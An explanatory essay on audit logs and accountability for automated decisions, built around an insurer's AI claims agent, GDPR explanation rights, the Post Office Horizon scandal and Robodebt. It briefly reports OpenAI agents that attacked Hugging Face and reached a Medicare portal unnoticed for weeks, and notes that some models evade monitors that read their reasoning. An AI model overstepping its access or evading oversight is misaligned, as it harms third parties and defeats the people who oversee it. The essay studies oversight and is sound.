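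Published percentages also depend on how researchers count. If a model writes that an answer "seems to be expected", one reviewer might count this as mentioning the hint and another might not. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) studies this problem in the automatic classifiers that researchers use to make these judgements. Some models can evade monitors that read their reasoning, so harmless-looking text does not prove that a decision was proper.

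The insurer can run similar tests on its own records. If the agent wrote that it refused the claim because of the invoice, an investigator can substitute an ordinary invoice and rerun the decision several times. If the refusal rate barely changes, the stated reason is probably wrong or incomplete. The investigator should also vary facts that the agent did not mention, such as the claimant's name or address, because they may have influenced the decision too.

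### The right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice explained what this requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The assessor, Dun & Bradstreet, then gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good.

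The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The insurer therefore could not meet it by sending the claimant the full log.

The changed-input test is closer to what the Court had in mind. Its press release, the Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the refused claim, the insurer might write:

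> Our software refused your claim automatically because its fraud score was 0.86 and our limit is 0.80. The software calculated the score from your claim and your customer record, which lists your policy's start date as 30 days before the claim. If the listed date had been 30 months before the claim, the score would have been 0.42 and we would have paid. You can correct this date, ask a person to review the decision, and give us your views.

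The log supplies some of this explanation, but not all of it:

| What the claimant needs to know | What the log can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Which personal data the insurer used | The fields and versions sent to the fraud model | Evidence of whether the data was true |
| How the insurer used it | The score, the limit and the rule version | An account of how the fraud model produced 0.86 |
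| What would have changed the result | The recorded inputs and the model version | A new test on a copy of that version |
| Why the rule is acceptable | Who approved it and when | A justification for the rule |

The model version matters because of the words "actually applied". If the supplier has replaced the fraud model, testing the new one would examine a procedure that the insurer did not use. The insurer could run a few standard tests when it makes each refusal and store the results, though this would create more personal data.

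The supplier might object that the details are a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company must then give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot make trade secrets prevail in every case. A log helps the authority check whether the explanation matches what happened, which was in doubt in the Austrian case.

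The right covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It may still apply when a person makes the final decision. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, an earlier judgment concerning the credit agency SCHUFA treated a score as an automated decision in itself when another company "draws strongly" on it in dealing with a contract. So if the insurer's staff nearly always follow the fraud score, the score's supplier may also owe the claimant an explanation.

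The log may also show that the insurer should not have made the decision this way. Article 22(4) of the GDPR generally forbids basing such decisions on health data unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest, with suitable safeguards. If the agent sent the claimant's medical details to the fraud model, the entry for e4 should show this, and the investigator would need to find out whether those details affected the score.

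Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a separate right to have the deployer explain the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that rely on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require the decision to be solely automated, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. Annex III's insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, so Article 86 probably would not cover this repair claim, and the claimant would have to rely on the GDPR.

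## Judging how far the record can be relied on

In the refused claim, the log correctly showed that the customer record gave a policy start date 30 days before the claim. The date itself may have been wrong, and no check on the log alone would have revealed that. Before an organisation bases its oversight on a log, it should ask five questions:

1. Were the entries true, and who controlled them?
2. Was the rule itself right?
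3. Are the outcomes visible?
4. Did anyone read the log in time?
5. Can outsiders obtain it?

### Were the entries true, and who controlled them?

In 2000, the UK's Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, across its branches. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the Post Office required the subpostmaster who ran it to pay the difference. The Post Office also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

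In simplified form, the calculation for cash was:

expected cash = opening cash + cash received − cash paid out

Suppose a branch starts with £10,000, receives £6,000 and pays out £4,000, so it should have £12,000. If a software fault counts a £2,000 receipt twice, the system calculates a balance of £14,000. The branch then appears to be £2,000 short, although nobody has taken anything.

About 580 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. The High Court judge, Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, had to decide whether faults like this could have caused the shortfalls. He also had to decide whether Fujitsu could change branch data remotely, and whether the system kept a log of such changes. The Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), which dealt with 42 criminal convictions, relied on his findings, including these:

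- Horizon had 25 faults that could affect branch accounts, and there was evidence that 22 of them had a lasting effect.
- Horizon did not alert subpostmasters to the faults.
- Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge.
- A transaction that Fujitsu inserted would look as though the subpostmaster had entered it.

The last finding is the most serious for anyone who relies on an audit log, because it means the field recording who acted could be false. Staff knew that remote changes were a problem. A 2010 note discussed a fault that affected about 40 branches. One proposed remedy was for Fujitsu to write a corrected value into each branch's account, but the note warned that this could lead to questions about "tampering".

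Fujitsu also held better evidence in its audit data, which recorded every keystroke at a branch. In the example above, an investigator could have used this data to check whether the subpostmaster entered the £2,000 once or twice. But the Post Office generally relied on management data, which Fraser described as confusing and contradictory. He could think of no sensible reason not to consult the audit data when the Post Office and a subpostmaster disagreed about an account.

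The Post Office charged Josephine Hamilton with theft and false accounting over a shortage of £36,644.89, although its own investigator had reported no evidence of theft. Someone had collected the audit data on a disc, but nobody examined it for software faults or signs of theft. She pleaded guilty to 14 counts of false accounting, and the Post Office agreed not to proceed with the theft charge if she repaid the money. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions and those of 38 others. In these cases, the prosecution had no evidence of a shortfall apart from Horizon's own data.

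The Post Office also used its convictions as evidence that Horizon worked. In January 2012, its board heard that the Post Office had won every prosecution that used evidence based on Horizon's integrity. But each conviction depended on the same unchecked data, so additional convictions were not further evidence that Horizon was accurate.

As with anomaly alarms, a system that is nearly always right can still provide poor evidence of wrongdoing when wrongdoing is rare. Suppose that, of every 100,000 branch statements, 100 show a false shortfall caused by software faults and 20 show a real one caused by theft. Theft then accounts for only 20 of the 120 shortfalls (17%). Lawyers for three of the convicted subpostmasters argued similarly that faults in Horizon were a more obvious explanation than so many people of good character suddenly turning to crime.

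Prosecutors wrongly pursued around 1,000 people, according to Lloyd's *Post Office scandal*. Over 14,000 claimants had received about £1,731 million in compensation by 30 September 2026, according to *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not finished reporting. The first volume of its final report, on the human impact and compensation, came out in July 2025. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, reported that the inquiry had concluded senior staff should have known Horizon was faulty. The inquiry's chair, Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said in July 2026 that the other five volumes were still some months away. They will give a chronological account of events from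 Horizon's creation onwards, so they may include further findings about who knew of the faults and when.

Hash chains and signatures would only have preserved Horizon's false entries, so the insurer needs other checks before it uses its log against anyone:

- **Separate the inputs from the results.** It should store what a person or system entered as well as the total that the software calculated, so that an investigator can repeat the calculation.
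- **List everyone who can write or change entries.** This includes administrators and suppliers. Each needs a separate identity, and nobody should be able to enter something under another person's name.
- **Compare disputed entries with an outside source**, such as the bank's statement.
- **Keep a register of known faults.** It should give the dates and the decisions each fault may have affected, and investigators should search it in every dispute.

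Fujitsu did keep such records. It had one type of document for reported problems and another for known errors, but subpostmasters and their lawyers did not get to see them.

### Was the rule itself right?

A log can be accurate in every detail and still record an unlawful decision. One example is Robodebt, a scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, in which the Australian government demanded that people repay welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid.

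The amount of benefit a person could receive depended on their income in each fortnight. The tax office, however, held figures for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt's software handled this mismatch by averaging:

1. It took the person's income for the period from the tax office.
2. It divided that income equally among the fortnights in the period.
3. It compared the result with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
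4. If the average was higher, and the person did not provide evidence to explain the difference, it calculated an overpayment and a debt.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. To keep the calculation simple, assume the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150 a fortnight.

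| For each fortnight on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$75 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$425 |
| **Debt after 13 fortnights** | **A$0** | **A$5,525** |

The student owes nothing but gets a demand for A$5,525. A perfect log of this decision would contain the correct tax figure, a correct division and comparison, and a copy of the letter. A replay would give the same debt. The government could have used the commitments and proofs described earlier to show that it applied the same rule to everyone. The error was in the rule's assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight.

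In November 2019, the government agreed to a court order declaring one such debt invalid. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of this, according to the Federal Court of Australia (2021) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in its *Report*. It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law.

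That warning would not appear in a log of individual decisions, because it concerned the rule as a whole. The insurer therefore needs a separate record for each rule, covering its purpose, its legal basis, who approved it, what evidence they had and any objections. For its fraud limit of 0.80, the record should contain the legal advice on automatic refusals and the test results that led someone to choose 0.80 over 0.90.

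Testing the rule requires facts from outside the software. A reviewer could take a random sample of 300 refused claims, obtain the original documents and work out the right decision for each without looking at the software's answer. If none of the refusals was wrong, the true error rate is probably below 1%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three divided by the sample size. For Robodebt, a comparison with payslips would quickly have found people like the student. A lawyer would still have to compare the rule with the law, because an unlawful rule may give the right amount in many cases.

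A good log is still useful once someone has found that a rule is wrong. If the log records whether each debt was calculated from actual or averaged income, the government can find everyone affected without waiting for them to complain.

Robodebt and Horizon also shared a failing in how disputes were handled. Under Robodebt, people had to look for old payslips to show that they did not owe the money. The Court of Appeal said that the Post Office "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". In both cases, an official calculation was treated as correct unless the person with the least access to the records could disprove it. When a claimant gives a plausible reason to doubt the insurer's calculation, the insurer should instead have to show why it is right.

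### Are the outcomes visible?

The insurer may want to know whether its refusals are correct, but its log mostly contains what happened after it paid claims. A later investigation may find that a repair it paid for never took place, while a refused claim may lead to no further events.

Suppose the insurer receives 10,000 claims, pays 9,000 and refuses 1,000 as likely fraud. It later finds 90 frauds among the claims it paid. If *x* is the number of frauds among the refused claims, then:

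share of all claims that were fraudulent = (90 + *x*) / 10,000

All, some or none of the refusals could be right, so *x* could be anything from 0 to 1,000, and the share is between 0.9% and 10.9%. Logging more detail about how the software reached each refusal would not narrow this range, because it would not show whether the claim was honest.

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Past decisions determine which cases have known outcomes, so those cases are not a fair sample of all cases. The problem is worse if the insurer trains its next fraud model on the log and labels every refused claim as fraud. The new model will then learn to repeat the old refusals, including the mistaken ones.

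Appeals give little information about how many refusals were wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 people appeal and the insurer finds that 30 of them were right. Then at least 3% of the refusals were wrong. If the other 20 appeals correctly failed, the share could still be as high as 98%, because nobody has checked the 950 claims without an appeal. People who appeal may have stronger cases, or just more time and confidence.

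Differences between decision-makers can help, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use them to evaluate predictions. Suppose the insurer gives 1,000 claims to each of two handlers at random:

| | Strict handler | Lenient handler |
|---|---|---|
| Claims refused | 150 | 50 |
| Claims paid | 850 | 950 |
| Frauds later found among paid claims | 10 | 40 |

The lenient handler paid 100 more claims than the strict one, including about 30 more frauds. About 70 of the extra claims were therefore honest, and the strict handler would probably have refused them. This calculation assumes that investigators find all the frauds and that the lenient handler would pay every claim that the strict one pays.

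Automation can remove this source of evidence. If the same software applies the same limit to every claim, there is no lenient handler to compare it with. The insurer can instead investigate a random sample of refusals. If 40 of 100 sampled claims are honest, the 95% confidence interval for the share of refusals that were wrong is about 30% to 50%, or roughly 300 to 500 of the 1,000. The investigators should not know what the software decided, because they might look harder for fraud in claims it refused. Including some paid claims among those they investigate would help hide the decisions.

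An investigation can establish whether a refused claim was honest, because that was already a fact when the insurer refused it, but not what would have happened if the insurer had paid. The claimant might have repaired the car and kept a job that required driving, or might have spent the money on something else. To estimate such effects, the insurer would have to pay a random selection of the claims it would normally refuse and compare those claimants with the ones it still refused. This costs money and can be unfair, so it may be better to include only claims that it came close to approving. Lenders face a harder problem, because no investigation can establish whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a loan.

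The claims log begins when a claim arrives at e1, so it omits customers who never submitted one because they found the form too difficult or expected a refusal. Suppose 2,000 customers claim after a hailstorm, but repair shops' figures suggest that 3,000 had damaged cars. The insurer would need a survey to find out why the other 1,000 or so did not claim, since some may have had minor damage or chosen to pay for the repair themselves. It could also log unfinished forms, but this would miss people who never opened one.

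Disputes can go missing in the same way. Horizon had no function for disputing a shortfall, so subpostmasters had to call a helpline, and the Post Office treated the shortfalls they challenged as undisputed debts. Some used their own or borrowed money to cover losses they did not accept responsibility for. Anyone counting disputes in Horizon would have found none, even though people had been complaining since 2000. For the insurer, a low number of complaints is reassuring only if claimants know they can complain and can do so easily.

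### Did anyone read it in time?

An organisation can remain unaware of a serious problem even when a log contains all the evidence of it. Two incidents involving OpenAI in 2026 show how long this can last.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | OpenAI's agents gain access to a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people |
| 11 to 13 July | An attack takes place on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets |
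| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible |
| August | OpenAI learns of the Medicare access |
| 26 August | METR publishes an independent reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI identified the likely source of the Hugging Face attack a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI did not learn of the Medicare access for at least 44 days.

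The surviving records were detailed enough for METR to establish the scale of the July incident. It reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. This is good evidence that a later investigator can learn a great deal from records that nobody acted on at the time. The dates alone do not explain the delay. Staff may not have looked at the records, or may have looked at separate parts without connecting them.

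The 37 days between OpenAI's finding and METR's report did not delay containment. OpenAI began containing its agents as soon as it had identified them, without waiting for the full reconstruction. An organisation needs a quick review to stop further harm and a slower one to explain what happened.

The total delay before the insurer acts has several parts:

delay = time to record + time until someone reads + time to understand + time to act

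The detection latency described earlier covers only the first part. If the insurer uploads entries within a second but reads them once a month, its oversight is slow despite its excellent latency.

Suppose the insurer makes 500 payments a day and a fault starts affecting 2% of them. With a monthly review, it could make 300 wrong payments before anyone notices. If a member of staff instead checks 20 random payments every day, the chance of seeing at least one wrong payment is:

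- after one day: 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%
- after ten days: 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ = 98%

The insurer would therefore probably find the fault before it had made 100 wrong payments, assuming the reader recognises a wrong payment on sight. Daily checks are a poor way to find a single serious event, such as one leaked medical file. To catch such events, the insurer needs alarms that go off rarely enough for staff to investigate each one.

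Reading the log late can also mean that the evidence is gone. If the insurer keeps entries for six months and audits them every December, the auditor will see nothing from January to May. Seema Misra recalled that unexplained shortfalls had appeared while a Post Office trainer was watching her work. By the time of a 2015 review, according to the Post Office, no transaction logs were available for her training period. The unfiltered audit data in Josephine Hamilton's case is no longer available either.

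The insurer should set a deadline for reading each type of entry, based on how quickly harm could spread. For example, it might require someone to review every blocked email within a working day. Missing the deadline should have a consequence, such as the software suspending the agent's permission to email outsiders until someone reviews the blocked emails. Whoever reads the entries must have the authority to stop the agent, or at least be able to reach someone with that authority whenever the agent is running.

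### Can outsiders obtain it?

People outside the organisation may be the only ones with a reason to look for its mistakes. The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu entitled it to any information Fujitsu held about Horizon, but limited how many requests for audit data it could make each year. When Misra's lawyers asked for Horizon data in 2009, Post Office staff objected to the cost of getting it from Fujitsu. The Court of Appeal held that the expense could not justify the Post Office's repeated failures to meet its legal duties.

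Defendants faced disclosure failures as well as the obstacle of cost. The official responsible for disclosure in Misra's case listed an article about Horizon's integrity as sensitive because the defence could use it to blame the system. The article had come from Misra herself, so she did not lose access to it, but the official's reason for listing it as sensitive was a reason to disclose it, since prosecutors must disclose material that might help the defence. As far as the Court of Appeal was aware, none of the 42 defendants had received Fujitsu's documents about reported problems and known errors.

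The prospect of disclosure can also discourage people from keeping records. In July 2013, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, recommended collecting all reports of Horizon faults in one place, and the Post Office set up a weekly conference call. After the third call, Clarke learned that someone had ordered the destruction of minutes from an earlier one and that some staff did not want any minutes at all. He replied that deciding not to record such material might amount to a conspiracy to pervert the course of justice. An earlier advice from Clarke, which said the Post Office had breached its disclosure duties, did not reach the convicted subpostmasters until November 2020.

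The insurer should therefore decide before any dispute who can see which parts of the log. Different people need different parts, and the insurer cannot publish the whole log because it contains other customers' data, suppliers' trade secrets and details that could help someone cheat or attack the insurer's systems.

| Who is asking | What they need | How to protect the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant | The events in their own claim, the data used and the rule version | Remove other people's data |
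| The claimant's expert | The inputs, the code or a way to test it, and the register of known faults | Confidentiality agreement and a supervised computer |
| A regulator or independent auditor | The whole log and a free choice of cases | Legal duty of secrecy and a record of every search |
| The public | Numbers of decisions, appeals, confirmed errors and serious faults | No individual cases, and no figures for very small groups |

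A confidentiality objection can be genuine, but the insurer should not decide whether it succeeds. An independent person could decide what the claimant's expert may see, as in the EU Court of Justice's procedure for trade secrets.

Letting the auditor choose the cases is as important as giving the auditor access to them. If the insurer selects 50 claims for the auditor, it can leave out the embarrassing ones. The audit is more reliable if the insurer first publishes the log's latest hash and fixes the list of claims, and the auditor then chooses from that list at random. The auditor can then detect whether the insurer changed or removed an entry after the choice. Whoever pays for an audit may also influence it, so a regulator could appoint the auditor and charge the insurer.

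*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes secure access for independent third parties among its priorities for overseeing advanced AI. This access covers more than logs, since it is mentioned in connection with testing systems that might hide harmful capabilities. Outsiders who can only read a log depend on what the organisation recorded, but if they can also run tests, they may discover behaviour that nobody thought to record.

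High retrieval costs can make a right of access useless. If it costs €200 to retrieve the supplier's records for a disputed payment of €150, a rational claimant will give up. The insurer's contract with the supplier of its fraud model should set a low price for retrieval and allow unlimited requests about disputed decisions. The insurer can spread the cost across all its claims. If it handles 10,000 claims a year, 100 retrievals at €200 each would cost €20,000, or €2 per claim. To deter any pointless requests, the insurer can require claimants to identify a particular decision and say what they dispute.

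### Is transparency the same as accountability?

Even if an outsider can obtain the whole log, nothing may change. Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without Knowing*, argue that being able to see inside a system does not amount to holding anyone responsible for it. Several of their objections apply to audit logs:

- *Power*: information has little effect if nobody can use it to impose consequences.
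- *Concealment*: an organisation can release so much material that readers miss the important parts.
- *Understanding*: someone can look at every component of a system without knowing how it behaves.
- *Time*: a system may change, so what a person sees at one moment may not explain an earlier or later decision.

They propose examining the people, institutions and technology in a system, not just the software. For the insurer, this would mean asking who chose the fraud limit and who gains from refusals, as well as how the model calculated 0.86.

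The Horizon case supports the objection about power. In 2009, *Computer Weekly* reported problems with the system, and two Members of Parliament passed on their constituents' concerns. Publicity alone did not stop the prosecutions, and convictions in the cases before the Court of Appeal continued until 2013. Holding the Post Office to account took courts with the power to demand documents and quash convictions.

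Nian and colleagues claim that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". They call a system accountable if an auditor can determine whether it followed its rules and who was responsible for any violation, and auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do so. If a system does not record who approved a payment, for instance, even an auditor with full legal powers could not identify the approver.

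The two positions are compatible. Ananny and Crawford deny that transparency is enough for accountability, while Nian and colleagues claim that accountability requires records. An organisation could accept both and conclude that it needs good records and somebody with the power to act on them. Bengio and colleagues likewise write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

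The claim that records are necessary needs some qualification. Nian and colleagues define accountability in terms of what an auditor can determine from the log, so their conclusion follows largely from the definition. Courts use a broader idea of accountability. Josephine Hamilton's original audit data is gone, so nobody can now use it to establish what caused her shortfall. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions anyway, because the Post Office had a duty to investigate and had not done so. The missing record counted against the Post Office, which should have examined it.

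That result still depended on records, including Fujitsu's fault reports, internal memos and lawyers' advice, but most of them were not records of her transactions. An insurer that logs its AI agent in great detail but keeps no minutes of the meetings where staff discussed the agent's faults would lack this kind of evidence.

The insurer could apply the same principle to its own disputes. If it had a duty to keep a record and cannot produce it within a fixed time, it would decide that point in the claimant's favour. For example, if it refuses a claim because the policy was 30 days old but cannot produce the original policy, it would accept the claimant's statement that the policy was 30 months old. This would give the insurer a financial reason to keep good records and be able to find them quickly. A dishonest claimant could exploit a known gap, such as a week when the log was down, so the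 rule should not apply when other reliable evidence contradicts the claimant. It should also not apply to data that the insurer deleted at the claimant's request.
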